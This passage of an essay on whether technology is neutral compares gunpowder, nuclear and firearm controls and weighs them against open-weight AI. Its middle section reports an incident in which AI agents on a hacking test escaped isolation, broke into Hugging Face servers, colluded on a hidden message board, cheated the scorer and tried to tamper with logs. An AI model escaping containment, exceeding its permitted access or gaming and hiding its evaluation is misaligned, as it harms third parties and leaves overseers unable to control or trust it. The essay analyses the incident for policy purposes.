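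None of the three has become greedier or less scrupulous, but the second began planning a fraud only after the tool arrived. The tool changed that person's intent if "intent" means plans, but not if it means lasting desires and scruples. In the harm formula, this change is a rise in m, the share of would-be misusers. How far m rises depends on how many people were close to the threshold. Finding that out requires evidence, such as cases in which access changed and intent did not.

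Some critics think that a tool can also alter desires. The philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek writes that a gun makes the person holding it a potential gunman. But Miller, who carried a rifle for about three years of military service, says it felt like "a heavy broomstick". Geoffrey Canada, who grew up in the South Bronx, remembered that a gun made him feel like a superhero, and that he knew he would eventually fire it if he kept carrying it. These two accounts don't show how common either reaction is. Morrow's argument doesn't depend on Canada's reaction being common, because it applies even if a tool leaves desires unchanged.

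Morrow says that mostly unrestricted research may still be the best policy, because the long-run effects of an invention are very hard to predict and because engineers who feared punishment for other people's misuse might stop inventing.

### The step that fails

With these objections in place, the faulty step in the argument from use is easy to find. In full, the argument runs:

1. A technology has no aims of its own.
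2. So the blame for a deliberate harm belongs to the people who chose to do it.
3. So the amount of harm depends only on what people intend.
4. So making the technology easier to obtain makes no difference to the amount of harm.

Pitt's essay supports the first two statements. The third, that availability makes no difference, doesn't follow from them, because what people do depends on what they can do and how easily, as well as on what they want. Bleach has no aims, but parents still keep it out of a toddler's reach. The third statement is a prediction about a population, so someone can consistently reject it while accepting the judgement that the object is not bad in itself.

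The philosopher Andrew Feenberg's *On Guns and other Devices* describes how the American National Rifle Association jumps from claiming that guns are innocent means to demanding that there be no gun control. It observes that a society where guns circulate freely differs from one that controls them strictly, which is true whether or not guns are neutral.

Some people who say that a technology is good or bad according to use can make their case without assuming that easier access does not increase misuse. Ng's case against regulating models rests on the balance of good and bad uses, which could favour him even if easier access increases misuse.

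### What survives

Much of the argument from use still holds. The same model helps both attackers and defenders, and nobody can make it useless to one group without affecting the other. Hugging Face used an open model to investigate a break-in to its own systems in July 2026. Ng is also right that any obstacle to using a model mainly affects people who want help with ordinary work.

As an invented example, suppose that 100 million people want a model and 1,000 of them would misuse it. A background check that judges 99% of each group correctly would stop 990 of the misusers, but it would also refuse about a million innocent people, or roughly a thousand for every misuser it caught. Such a check would be absurd for kitchen knives, but it might be justified for something that let its owner start a pandemic. Which of these a given AI model resembles depends on the damage each misuser could do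 and on what the refused people would lose, not on whether the technology is neutral.

### Harm that nobody intended

The harms discussed so far were deliberate, or at least foreseeable to the people causing them, but many technologies also hurt people by accident. Doctors gave patients thalidomide to relieve nausea, and it had disastrous side effects that neither its makers nor its users foresaw. Morrow's version of the neutrality thesis allows for such cases by attributing the harm to ignorance. That may be a fair judgment of the people involved, but it doesn't help anyone decide how widely to sell a new drug.

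The harm formula leaves out accidents, because m counts only people who mean to do harm. The expected accidental harm per year is the number of users, multiplied by the chance that each causes an accident that year, multiplied by the average damage per accident. Even if no one meant to do harm, ten times as many users would cause ten times as many accidents, unless the new users were more careful than the existing ones.

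Negligence lies between accident and malice. A negligent person doesn't want the harm but fails to take reasonable care to prevent it. The largest AI incident of summer 2026 raises the question of whether "use" can explain such harm.

In July, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face while taking a test. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, running programs and reacting to the results. The test, ExploitGym, measured how well the agents could break into software, and they were supposed to take it on isolated computers. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company ran such tests with weaker safeguards than its public products have because it wanted to learn what the models could do. The agents got out of their isolation and looked for answers elsewhere.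 They ran programs on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one, and obtained a limited amount of private data.

Two researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour and published their findings as Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. According to a summary by Greenblatt (2026) under the same title, about 1,200 agents that should have been working separately shared an unauthorised message board between 7 and 13 July. Within four hours they had a way to cheat on the whole test. They then spent days trying to get the scoring program to accept the cheated answers, and some tried to tamper with its logs. OpenAI adds that its scoring program never made the check they were trying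 to defeat, so the effort gained them no marks.

OpenAI calls the events "dangerous actions that no human directed". Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had "no malicious intent" (The Record, *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*). Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" (Fortune, 2026). The purpose of the test was, if anything, good, since OpenAI used the results to decide which safeguards its products needed. On a simple version of the argument from use, well-meant use should have had a good result.

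A defender of the argument can reply that OpenAI's staff chose the set-up. They reduced the safeguards and gave the agents tasks that might have had no solution, with no good way to give up. In an earlier training run that contributed to the main model involved, the agents increasingly tried to cheat by probing the systems around them, and the training reinforced this behaviour. One team noticed the message board and forbidden internet access in late May, but the people who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not understand what was happening, and the tests resumed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed and failed to act on several such signs. On this view, OpenAI could be at fault without having intended harm, just as a dog's owner can be at fault for leaving the gate open.

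This reply works as an account of responsibility, but it stretches "use" to include how a developer trains, contains and tests a model before any customer uses it. Anyone who accepts that can no longer cite the argument from use as a reason to regulate only applications, because some of the choices that determine the harm come earlier. Mekelberg's version can accommodate this because it already counts inventors and regulators, but the point is harder to reconcile with Ng's proposal to regulate application by application.

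The incident also makes Pitt's first step harder to defend. John Danaher, a philosopher writing for the technology-ethics institute IEET, observed some years ago that people could, for the time being, still see every technology as a tool in a user's hands, and that this makes neutrality more plausible. OpenAI's agents don't fit that description well. One agent's recorded reasoning describes the attack on Hugging Face as "arguably unauthorized", followed by a reminder of the goal. A critic could say that software which considers whether an action is permitted, and then takes it anyway, has something like aims. A neutralist could answer that OpenAI set the goal, and that the recorded words are another product of the agent's training. People can hold OpenAI responsible without settling this, just as they can blame a dog's owner without deciding whether dogs have intentions.

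The main model in the attack was an internal one that OpenAI had not released, so keeping the weights closed did not prevent the break-in. Wider access would still affect how often such accidents happen. OpenAI, which has a commercial interest in closed models, expects that many outside models, including open ones, will soon have comparable abilities. Each organisation running such a model would then choose its own set-up. If each had a 1% chance a year of a similar accident, the chance of at least one accident in a year would be about 10% with ten organisations and 99% with 500. Those figures are also invented, and they probably overstate the danger from small operators, few of whom could afford to run 1,200 agents for a week.

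## What kept gunpowder and nuclear fission from wider misuse

Governments have not relied on good intentions to prevent the misuse of gunpowder or nuclear fission, which people often cite as precedents when they say that AI is good or bad depending on its use. Anyone who wants to misuse a technology needs knowledge, materials, skill and money, and governments have tried to make at least one of these hard to get. For fission, they mostly controlled the fissile material, and far fewer countries have nuclear weapons today than President Kennedy feared in 1963. For gunpowder, they spent centuries trying to control saltpeter, a scarce ingredient, but the technology spread anyway.

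### Why promises about nuclear energy were not enough

In November 1945, three months after the bombing of Hiroshima, the leaders of the United States, Britain and Canada declared that there was no adequate defence against atomic weapons and that no country could keep them to itself. Many people wanted to outlaw the bomb through a treaty under which countries would develop atomic energy for peaceful purposes and promise not to put it in weapons. This proposal roughly followed the view that a technology's harm depends on how people use it.

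Five consultants to the US State Department, including Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb, rejected the idea of relying on countries' promises to use atomic energy only for peaceful purposes. In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, known as *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) wrote that peaceful and military work on atomic energy are "in much of their course interchangeable and interdependent". A country with a peaceful nuclear industry would already have much of what it needed for weapons and could prepare an atomic attack in secret, so its neighbours would find it hard to trust its promise not to. The consultants thought this fear would push governments into secret weapons programmes, perhaps including some that had never wanted a bomb.

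They also doubted that inspectors could solve the problem alone. By one estimate, a single uranium-processing plant would need 300 inspectors. The inspectors would have to question people of any rank and track where scientists, and probably students, worked. They would need to know as much as the operators they checked, but few people with that knowledge would want to spend their careers looking for evidence of bad faith.

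The consultants therefore proposed that an international agency, the Atomic Development Authority, take over the dangerous activities. A history from Y-12, the nuclear weapons plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, credits Oppenheimer with the idea of controlling uranium mines and giving countries small quantities of ore for peaceful uses only. An inspector who found a country secretly running its own plant would then not need to work out what it was for, because running it at all would break the rules.

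Nobody on the board expected secrecy to last. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* said that the American nuclear monopoly would "inevitably disappear" and that the board's plan would only speed this up. The Soviet Union vetoed a version of the plan at the United Nations, and countries went on to build their own nuclear industries.

### Three physicists and a library

Secrecy about bomb design turned out to be a weak barrier. In the spring of 1964 the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory at Livermore, California, which designed nuclear weapons for the US government, began a secret project called the Nth Country Experiment. Four countries had nuclear weapons, and officials wanted to know how hard it would be for the next, or "Nth", country to design a bomb without classified information.

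According to the National Security Archive (2025), a research group that collects and publishes declassified documents, the laboratory gave the task to David Dobson and David Pipkorn, two physicists who had just finished their doctorates. Robert Selden joined in 1965, and Pipkorn later left. The physicists could read anything in the open literature and use the laboratory's computers, but they had to avoid classified material. They communicated with their supervising committee only in writing, because an expert might give away an answer by raising an eyebrow.

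The laboratory expected the work to take a year, but the physicists, working part-time, took three and had a finished design by April 1967. James Frank, the weapons designer who edited the final report, later told them that the device would have made "a pretty impressive bang", on the scale of the Hiroshima bomb.

The participants in the Nth Country Experiment knew that a bomb was possible, a great advantage over the scientists of the Manhattan Project, who had not been sure. Burr (2003), in *1960s "Nth Country Experiment" Foreshadows Today's Concerns*, quotes General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, testifying in 1945 that the big secret was "that the thing went off". The participants also had two decades of published physics to draw on.

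The experiment showed much less about building a bomb than about designing one. *Weekly Document 8* (2012), a post on a blog about nuclear secrecy, points out that a paper design is nothing compared with producing the material and assembling the device without dying. Livermore estimated that the plants to make the material would have cost about $60 million in 1960s money, then about $10 million a year, with several hundred staff. The design had taken three person-years. Asked whether any three physicists could have done it, Frank suggested not, since these were in the top quarter of Americans with physics doctorates. He also doubted that a country could learn to make bombs from stolen blueprints, because so much of the understanding is hard to write down.

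Sandberg and Nelson model an attack as a chain of steps in which the hardest step is the main obstacle. For a country or terrorist group without fissile material, a published design would barely change the chance of success. For a group that had stolen the material, it could remove one of the last obstacles. This may be why the US Energy Department, when it released the report on the experiment, withheld even the list of unclassified publications the physicists had read. Selden said decades later that a terrorist group could build a nuclear weapon if it were "really technically savvy" and had a lot of resources.

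### Kennedy's forecast and the treaty

In *The President's News Conference* (1963), Kennedy said he was "haunted by the feeling" that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975, and that a president in the 1970s might face as many as 25. By 1975 there were six, or seven counting Israel, which has never acknowledged its arsenal. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) lists nine: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. South Africa built a few bombs and later dismantled them.

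Kennedy made his forecast while arguing for a ban on nuclear tests, and said that the number of nuclear powers would rise "unless we are successful". The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned most kinds of test a few months later. The Non-Proliferation Treaty followed in 1968. Countries without nuclear weapons that join it agree not to acquire them and to let the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect their nuclear material. In return they get access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise that the nuclear powers will work towards disarmament. This is close to the system of pledges and inspectors that the consultants of 1946 thought inadequate, although countries that export nuclear equipment have added their own controls.

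The consultants predicted some of the failures. India, which never signed the treaty, tested a nuclear device in 1974 and called the test a peaceful explosion. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. North Korea joined the treaty, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. SIPRI estimates that North Korea may now have assembled about 60 warheads.

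Yet control of material can't explain why so few countries have built nuclear weapons. Germany and Japan have had the industry and the scientists to build them for decades but haven't, largely because the United States promised to defend them and because a bomb would have alarmed their neighbours. In cases like these intent mattered more than access, which supports part of the argument from use. But alliances and treaties gave these governments reasons not to want a bomb, and those reasons can weaken. The Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conference in May 2026 was the third in a row to end without an agreed document, and SIPRI reports that several European countries want closer arrangements with the French and British nuclear forces.

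Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda both wanted nuclear weapons, but neither they nor any other private group is known to have obtained one. Even a government with money can fail to build one. Libya bought equipment and a weapon design from the smuggling network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, but still had no bomb when it gave up its programme in 2003.

### Saltpetre and the state

Nobody could take back the knowledge of gunpowder once it had spread from China across Asia. In *The guns of Kaifêng-Fu*, Needham (1979) traced its invention to Chinese alchemists looking for ways to prolong life. He disputed the cliché that the Chinese used it only for fireworks, arguing that its military use was widespread in China by the eleventh century. Janet Hunter's introduction to the lecture explains that knowledge of it reached the Islamic world and Europe mainly in the second half of the thirteenth century.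 Historians don't know exactly who carried it, but candidates include friars visiting the Mongol court, merchants and perhaps Chinese craftsmen.

European rulers could still try to control the ingredients. Two were cheap and plentiful, but England imported most of the third, saltpetre, at great expense. *Saltpeter*, a review in Reviews in History of a book by the historian David Cressy, describes the English crown's century and a half of attempts to escape this dependence. In 1558 as much as 90% of the country's saltpetre came from abroad. Elizabeth I let agents called saltpetermen take it wherever they found it, mostly by digging up stables, dovecotes and cellars. By the end of her reign they supplied up to half of the kingdom's annual needs, and people hated them. One let his workers dig up churches. The Grand Remonstrance, the list of grievances that Parliament presented to Charles I shortly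 before the Civil War, included complaints about the saltpetermen.

The crown did this mainly to secure enough gunpowder for its own wars. Stopping private people from misusing gunpowder was at most a secondary aim, so the history is a poor test of how well a government can prevent crime by controlling an ingredient. It is a better test of whether one state can keep a military technology from others.

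Britain came close to controlling the world's supply of saltpetre, the main ingredient of gunpowder, after 1757, when its conquest of Bengal gave it about 70% of world production. The French blamed their defeat in the Seven Years War on shortages. They then reorganised production at home under the chemist Antoine Lavoisier, and raised it from 832 tons in 1775 to 1,273 tons in 1784. When the American colonies rebelled in 1775, they could produce only a fraction of the saltpetre they needed, but France supplied them with all the gunpowder they needed. Britain's control of most of the saltpetre supply did not keep gunpowder from the rebels, because France had its own source and a reason to share it. By the end of the nineteenth century, new explosives had ended Britain's need for saltpetre.

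Historians disagree about how gunpowder changed states. In the 1950s Michael Roberts argued that firearms required drilled, permanent armies, and that the cost of these armies forced rulers to build modern states. Others extended the idea to explain European conquests overseas. Sharman (2018), in *Myths of military revolution*, argues against this that European expeditions to Asia, Africa and the Americas lacked the features of this military revolution. He attributes European expansion before the Industrial Revolution to local allies and, above all, to deference towards powerful non-European states. Needham thought that gunpowder destroyed Europe's feudal order, which rested on cavalry and castles, while the Chinese empire absorbed it over several centuries and kept its basic structure. If he is right, the same technology had very different effects in two societies, and neither ease of access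 nor the motives of individual users explains the difference.

Modern governments watch private buyers much more closely. Under EU Regulation 2019/1148, in force since 2021, members of the public may not buy or possess the most dangerous ingredients for explosives above set concentrations, unless their country has a licensing scheme and gives them a licence. To decide whether applicants may have access, officials consider their intentions, whether something safer would do, and whether they have a criminal record. Shops and online marketplaces must report suspicious transactions within 24 hours, both for these substances and for a second list of more ordinary ones that includes saltpetre. The scheme is tolerable partly because few households have any use for the substances on the first list.

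### The cases compared

| Case | What was scarce | Who controlled it | What happened when control failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gunpowder before 1300 | Knowledge of how to make it | Chinese officials and craftsmen, loosely | The knowledge crossed Asia, and European armies adopted it |
| Gunpowder, 1500 to 1800 | Saltpetre | Monarchs, then the East India Company | Rivals increased their own production and supplied each other's enemies |
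| Ingredients for explosives in the EU today | Permission to buy | Governments, with shops reporting to them | One buyer may obtain enough for an attack, but must find more for the next |
| Nuclear weapon design | Expert knowledge | Government laboratories | Three physicists produced a credible design, but no bomb |
| Material for nuclear weapons | The material and the plants that make it | Governments, exporters and international inspectors | A few more countries built bombs, but no private group is known to have done so |

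### Where open weights fit

Until a developer has trained a model, AI looks fairly similar to fission. Much of the science is public, as it was for the Livermore physicists, and the scarce things are money, skill and a physical product, advanced chips. According to *Double-edged tech*, a policy brief from the Centre for Future Generations, people can share data, algorithms and models without effort, but computing power is easier to trace. Training an advanced model takes thousands of specialised chips in a large data centre that uses a lot of electricity. A government has some chance of finding that data centre, as it has of finding a uranium plant.

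The comparison changes once a model has been trained, because copying its weights costs almost nothing. A bomb uses up its material, and the next one needs as much again, but a model can be used or shared without being used up. Someone who obtained the Livermore design would still have had to pay for the bomb material, whereas someone who downloads a model gets the result of the expensive training free.

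Chips are still an obstacle at this stage, but a smaller one, because someone intent on misuse can rent enough of them to run even a large open model.

How much this matters depends on the kind of harm. A hacker works on computers, so a capable model may be able to carry out most of an attack. Someone who wants to make a biological weapon still needs a laboratory, materials and practical skill, so a model's help is closer to what the Livermore design offered. A model would help more if it could coach people through the practical work that Frank thought no blueprint could teach.

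The strongest reason to take the nuclear comparison seriously is that peaceful and dangerous work overlap in AI at least as much as in fission. The Acheson-Lilienthal report argued in 1946 that because of this overlap in fission, a promise of peaceful use gives other people little protection, and the same applies to AI. The nuclear record also weakens the common claim that controlling AI is hopeless because the knowledge is already out. In 1967 the knowledge needed for a credible bomb design was in public libraries, yet only a handful of countries have acquired the bomb since.

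Fission also shows that people can benefit from a technology without possessing the dangerous part. Hundreds of millions of households use nuclear electricity without needing any uranium, and customers of a hosted model likewise get its answers without holding its weights. The comparison is imperfect because electricity is the same whoever supplies it, whereas people who run their own models can alter them, keep their data private and carry on working if a company closes their account. Ordinary users lose these benefits when weights are withheld, but they lose almost nothing by not having uranium.

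AI also differs from nuclear weapons in the damage it has done. A nuclear weapon can destroy a city, while most misuse of AI so far has done far less damage. Chips are also much less specific to dangerous uses than bomb material is. The Centre for Future Generations notes that some American universities own 100 to 300 of the advanced chips that AI developers want most, for ordinary research, and says it may be an overreaction to treat every such chip as dual-use. It is also unclear how much computing power a dangerous model requires. Inspectors who watched only for enormous training runs might have missed GLM-5.3, which Z.ai made by fine-tuning an earlier model.

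Existing law on dual-use goods doesn't fit software well. The Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among 42 countries on controlling exports of such goods, covers some software but exempts any that is "generally available to the public". Publishing software can therefore remove it from control, whereas a country can keep controlling uranium however many others have it.

Gunpowder is a better guide than fission to what one AI company's restraint can achieve, because that depends on what its rivals release. Britain's control of saltpetre didn't keep gunpowder from the Americans, because France was willing to supply it. Similarly, an American company that keeps its model weights private can't stop a Chinese company from publishing weights that are nearly as good.

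Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has proposed something closer to the plan of 1946. Daily Baltic's *Russell warns open-weight AI could put weapons in billions of hands* (2026) reports his view that, within a year, open-weight models could pose a threat comparable to giving weapons to billions of people. Few people have the hardware to run the most capable models, so billions is too many if he means those, but his remedy doesn't depend on the number. Because nobody can contain the software once it is released, he suggests that manufacturers make chips with a security lock that users can't remove. This would control the material and give up on controlling the knowledge. The Centre for Future Generations found that chips did not yet have comparable features, such as remote shutdown or location verification, and that adding them would take considerable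 money and time. A lock on new chips would also not affect the millions already in use.

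## Cases in which access changed and intent did not

Nuclear weapons are a poor test of whether access matters independently of intent, because many governments that never built a bomb also had good reasons not to want one. A better test is a case in which a means of doing harm became harder or easier to obtain for reasons unrelated to anyone's motives. If harm falls when access falls and intent stays the same, access has an effect of its own. Researchers call such a case a natural experiment because it resembles a trial in which they change one thing and leave the rest alone.

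The main complication is substitution, which means that people who lose one means turn to another. Suppose that a restriction blocks a group of people, that a share r of them switch to something else, and that the substitute does q times as much harm per attempt as the original. The restriction then prevents this share of the harm they would have done:

1 − r × q

If everyone switches to something equally harmful, r and q are both 1 and the restriction prevents no harm. If half switch to something a fifth as harmful, it prevents 90% of the harm. A restriction can work even when most people switch, if the substitute is much less dangerous.

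### Household gas in Britain

In the 1950s, British homes cooked with coal gas, which contained poisonous carbon monoxide, and gas poisoning accounted for about half of all suicides in England and Wales. Over the next two decades, suppliers switched to gas without carbon monoxide, mainly for commercial and technical reasons. The change reached every household on the network, whether or not anyone there was suicidal.

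Clarke and Mayhew's *British Gas Suicide Story and Its Criminological Implications* (1988) found that suicides in Britain fell by about a third between 1963 and 1975, while they kept rising in most other European countries. Lester's *Controlling Crime Facilitators* also gives Clarke and Mayhew's counts for 1958 and 1977.

| Year | All suicides, England and Wales | By household gas | By other means |
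|---|---|---|---|
| 1958 | 5,298 | 2,637 | 2,661 |
| 1963 | 5,714 | about 2,290 | about 3,430 |
| 1975 | 3,693 | almost none | about 3,690 |
| 1977 | 3,944 | 8 | 3,936 |

The estimate of how many people switched methods depends on the years compared. Between 1958 and 1977, deaths by gas fell by 2,629 and deaths by other means rose by 1,275. If all of those extra deaths were substitutions, switching offset nearly half of the fall in gas deaths. But more than half of the rise had happened by 1963, when gas still caused about 2,290 deaths a year. From 1963 to 1975, as gas deaths almost disappeared, deaths by other means rose by only about 260, or roughly a ninth of the fall. This could still underestimate switching, since deaths by other means might have fallen without it.

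The timing makes other explanations difficult. *The coal gas story* (Kreitman, 1976) found that gas suicides fell in every age group of both sexes between 1960 and 1971, as the carbon monoxide content of domestic gas fell. Kreitman judged that neither better psychiatric services nor voluntary agencies could have produced this pattern. The economy could not have produced it either. *Suicide, unemployment, and domestic gas detoxification in Britain* (Kreitman and Platt) points out that unemployment rose between 1962 and 1971 while suicide fell, contrary to earlier British experience. Suicide by other means did follow unemployment closely between 1955 and 1980, with a correlation of 0.88 (1 would be a perfect match), so some of the rise in those suicides may reflect a worsening economy and not people switching from gas.

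An article in New Society (1973) offered a rival explanation. Attempts by self-poisoning had increased, so perhaps suicidal people had moved to means that doctors could more often treat. If so, r was high and q was low, meaning that many people still acted on the wish to die but more of them survived. That would also be an effect of access.

The effect differed by age and sex. *Method availability and the prevention of suicide*, a re-analysis published in 2000, found that a rise in fatal overdoses offset part of the gain among women and younger men. Among older men, overdoses rose only slightly and suicides by all other means fell. The fall in suicides by other means suggests that something besides gas was also improving for older men, so the change in the gas supply probably doesn't explain their whole decline. The re-analysis concluded that the effect of removing a method depends on how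 popular it was and on whether people have an alternative they find acceptable.

The change of gas had a smaller effect on total suicides in two other countries, Scotland and the Netherlands, according to Clarke and Mayhew's *Crime as Opportunity* (1989). Clarke and Mayhew thought that a general rise in suicide had hidden the benefit there, but they could not rule out that people had switched to other methods. Lester found signs of switching in the Netherlands but none in Scotland or Northern Ireland.

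Clarke and Mayhew argued that if opportunity affects an act as strongly motivated as suicide, it must also affect crime, most of which has weaker motives. This is persuasive for impulsive crimes but less so for professional ones. A person in crisis may feel differently a day later, but someone who makes a living from extortion will probably look for another method.

### Whether the weapon changes how often an assault kills

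Criminologists have asked whether the weapon used in an attack affects the chance of death or only reflects how much the attacker wants to kill. Marvin Wolfgang, who studied homicide in Philadelphia, took the second view in 1958. He thought that taking away guns would prevent few homicides, because offenders would pick another weapon.

In *Is Gun Control Likely To Reduce Violent Killings?* (1968), Zimring compared knife and gun attacks in Chicago police records for 1965 to 1967. The police recorded 16,127 non-fatal knife attacks and 391 knife killings, against 5,583 non-fatal gun attacks and 777 gun killings. About 2 in 100 knife attacks were fatal, compared with 12 in 100 gun attacks. Most killers did not seem determined to kill. In 1967, 82% of killings arose from quarrels, over half involved drinking, and 70% of the people shot dead had only one wound, although most guns can fire several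 times.

Zimring studied four weeks of attacks to test the objection that people who seriously mean to kill choose guns, using the location of the wound as a rough sign of intent. About 70% of knife attacks, but only 56% of gun attacks, caused wounds in dangerous parts of the body. He then counted every gun attack as serious, but only those knife attacks that caused deeper wounds in dangerous places. This assumption strongly favoured his critics, yet guns still killed two and a half times as often as knives.

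If every gun attacker had used a knife instead, with average results, r would be 1 and q about a fifth, and gun killings would have fallen by four-fifths. Zimring declined to predict this, because some killers are single-minded and nobody could count them. He said only that the effect of removing guns looked "quite substantial". The magazine Reason (1977) objected that Americans may be worse with knives because their culture makes them hesitate to rely on a weapon they think inferior. If guns became scarce, people might learn to use knives better, and q would rise.

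*The Association of Firearm Caliber With Likelihood of Death From Gunshot Injury* (Braga and Cook, 2018) compares shootings with one another rather than with knife attacks. It covers nearly all the gun homicides in Boston between 2010 and 2014 and a random sample of the non-fatal shootings, and identifies the calibre (roughly, the width of the bullet) in 367 cases. Calibre had no significant relation to the circumstances of the attack, the number of shots or the number and place of the wounds, so shooters with larger-calibre guns did not seem more determined or more skilled. But the odds of death (deaths divided by survivals) were 2.3 times as high with medium calibres as with small ones, and 4.5 times as high with large ones. Braga and Cook estimated that Boston would have had 39.5% fewer gun homicides if every shooter had used a small-calibre gun.

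The estimate depends partly on statistical adjustment. In the unadjusted counts, the odds of death are 3 times as high for large calibres, not 4.5 times. If calibre were effectively random, adjusting for other factors should change the ratio little. Braga and Cook acknowledge that people who choose larger guns may be more determined in ways that police files don't record. Even the smaller ratio is hard to reconcile with the idea that only the shooter's intent decides who dies.

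These studies measure what happens after an attack begins, so they give little evidence of how many attackers would find a substitute. Braga and Cook cite a survey in which the research organisation RAND asked gun-policy experts that question. The typical expert who favoured loose gun laws thought 90% of prevented gun homicides would happen anyway by other means, while the typical expert who favoured strict laws thought 20% would. Lester's comparisons of American regions support the second group, since gun killings were more common where more people owned guns, and killings by other means were not significantly rarer there. But Lester did not adjust for other differences between the regions, such as poverty.

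### Australia's 1996 gun law

In 1996 a gunman killed 35 people at Port Arthur in Tasmania. Australia responded by banning semi-automatic rifles and pump-action rifles and shotguns, tightening licences and buying back the newly illegal guns. According to *Mass shootings and firearm control*, a 2020 draft paper from the Australian Institute of Criminology, people surrendered about 660,000 newly restricted guns in a year. This was a large and sudden cut in access, but it is a weaker test of the effect of access than the change in the gas supply, because the massacre itself may have changed how Australians felt about guns and gun deaths had already been falling for years.

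The dispute is almost entirely about the decline in gun deaths that began before the 1996 law. *Australia's 1996 gun law reforms*, published in 2006, found that gun deaths, gun homicides and gun suicides all fell at least twice as fast after the law as before. A follow-up ten years later found a smaller difference, with total gun deaths falling by 3% a year before the law and 5% a year afterwards, according to Macquarie University's *Australia 20 years after gun reform no mass shootings, declining firearm deaths*. At 3% a year, 100 annual deaths become 74 after ten years, and at 5% they become 60. The faster fall was statistically significant for gun suicides but not for gun homicides. Australia also had no shooting in which five or more victims died in the two decades after the law, which is stronger evidence than a few such years would be because mass shootings are rare.

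Baker and McPhedran (2007), in *Gun Laws and Sudden Death*, compared deaths after the law with a projection of the earlier trend. They concluded that the law had no effect on gun homicide and may have affected only gun suicide. Neill and Leigh (2007) replied that this result disappears if the analysis starts from an earlier year or uses the logarithm of the death rate. The logarithm matters because a downward straight line eventually predicts fewer than zero deaths, which no law could achieve. A straight line in the logarithm represents a constant percentage decline, which never reaches zero.

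Other methods gave results closer to Baker and McPhedran's. *The Australian firearms buyback and its effect on gun deaths* tested for a change in the trend without assuming when it happened and found no large effect on gun homicide or suicide. *The Effect of the Australian National Firearms Agreement on Suicide and Homicide* (2018) reported that suicides by means other than guns were falling too, by 4.4% a year, so some general improvement may explain part of the fall in gun suicides. *Declines in the Lethality of Suicide Attempts Explain the Decline in Suicide* found that attempts with guns began to fall before the buyback. It still attributes the fall to reduced access to guns, but the buyback can't have started it.

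In their review, *The Effects of the 1996 National Firearms Agreement in Australia*, Ramchand and Saunders considered the evidence strongest for reductions in gun suicides, mass shootings and killings of women. Australia's experience is therefore moderate evidence that access matters for some kinds of harm, but weak evidence about its effect on ordinary homicide.

The fullest review of the wider evidence is the fifth edition of RAND's survey of 18 kinds of gun policy, published in January (RAND, 2026). It draws on 207 studies, compared with 67 in the first edition. RAND is now more confident that laws requiring a permit to buy a gun may reduce both gun homicides and total homicides. The effect on total homicides matters more, because the total would not fall if everyone switched weapons. An earlier edition, which RAND described in *Evidence About Effects of Gun Policies Grows* (2023), found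 supportive evidence that laws on keeping guns away from children reduce gun homicides and self-injuries among young people.

We Are The Mighty, an American military-interest website, reports in its account of the 2026 review that background checks have less effect when officials enforce them poorly or buyers can easily avoid them. Bans on gun possession by people under domestic-violence restraining orders reduce killings of partners, and the evidence is stronger where the law also requires those people to hand over their guns. Austria tightened its rules in 1997, and *Firearms and violence in Europe*, a systematic review, reports that the share of homicides committed with guns fell from 9% in 1998 to 2.6% in 2008. Gun homicides then rose again, which researchers there attributed to the economic crisis and its consequences. This suggests that motives can change even when access rules are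 in place.

### Published attack code

Software resembles AI more than gas or guns do, because the dangerous thing is information that people can copy. Someone who finds a flaw in a program can tell its maker privately, publish a description, or publish attack code (a working program that exploits the flaw). Publication quickly widens access and presumably leaves attackers' motives unchanged.

*Before We Knew It* (2012), by Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitraş, used records from millions of computers running Symantec's security software to trace attacks on flaws that the public did not yet know about. These attacks lasted 312 days on average before the flaws were disclosed. After disclosure, the number of attacks rose, in the most extreme case, by 100,000 times. The records cover a small set of flaws that attackers had already found worth using. Disclosure also often comes with a patch, which attackers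 can study to find the flaw, so the increase can't be attributed to the publication of attack code alone.

Sabyasachi Mitra and Sam Ransbotham came closer to isolating the effect of publicity in *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (2015). Using alerts from the clients of an American security company, they compared flaws that their discoverers had disclosed in full with flaws disclosed in a limited way. After full disclosure, attacks came earlier, spread faster and reached more of the possible targets, but the total volume of attacks was no higher. Attackers seem to have reached the less publicised flaws eventually, so limited disclosure mostly delayed attacks.

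Delaying disclosure of a software flaw helps only if defenders use the extra time, and publicity can make them work faster. Ashish Arora and colleagues, in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010), found that disclosure made a software company about two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. If that shortens the unprotected period to two-fifths of its former length, disclosure reduces total attacks on unpatched machines when it multiplies daily attacks by less than 2.5, and increases them when it multiplies daily attacks by more. In practice the threshold is lower, because many users install patches late and disclosure hurries them less than it hurries the company.

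The trade-off helps explain why people who discover a security flaw often tell the company first and publish after a fixed delay. Z.ai followed similar reasoning when it gave GLM-5.3 to selected security partners before everyone else. But a head start for defenders doesn't end the danger in the same way, because a patch permanently fixes one flaw, while a capable model can keep finding new ones.

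### When restricting access works

Restricting a means of harm works best when the people it stops are impulsive or unskilled, when they have no close substitute, and when they can't easily get round the control. AI models meet these conditions unevenly.

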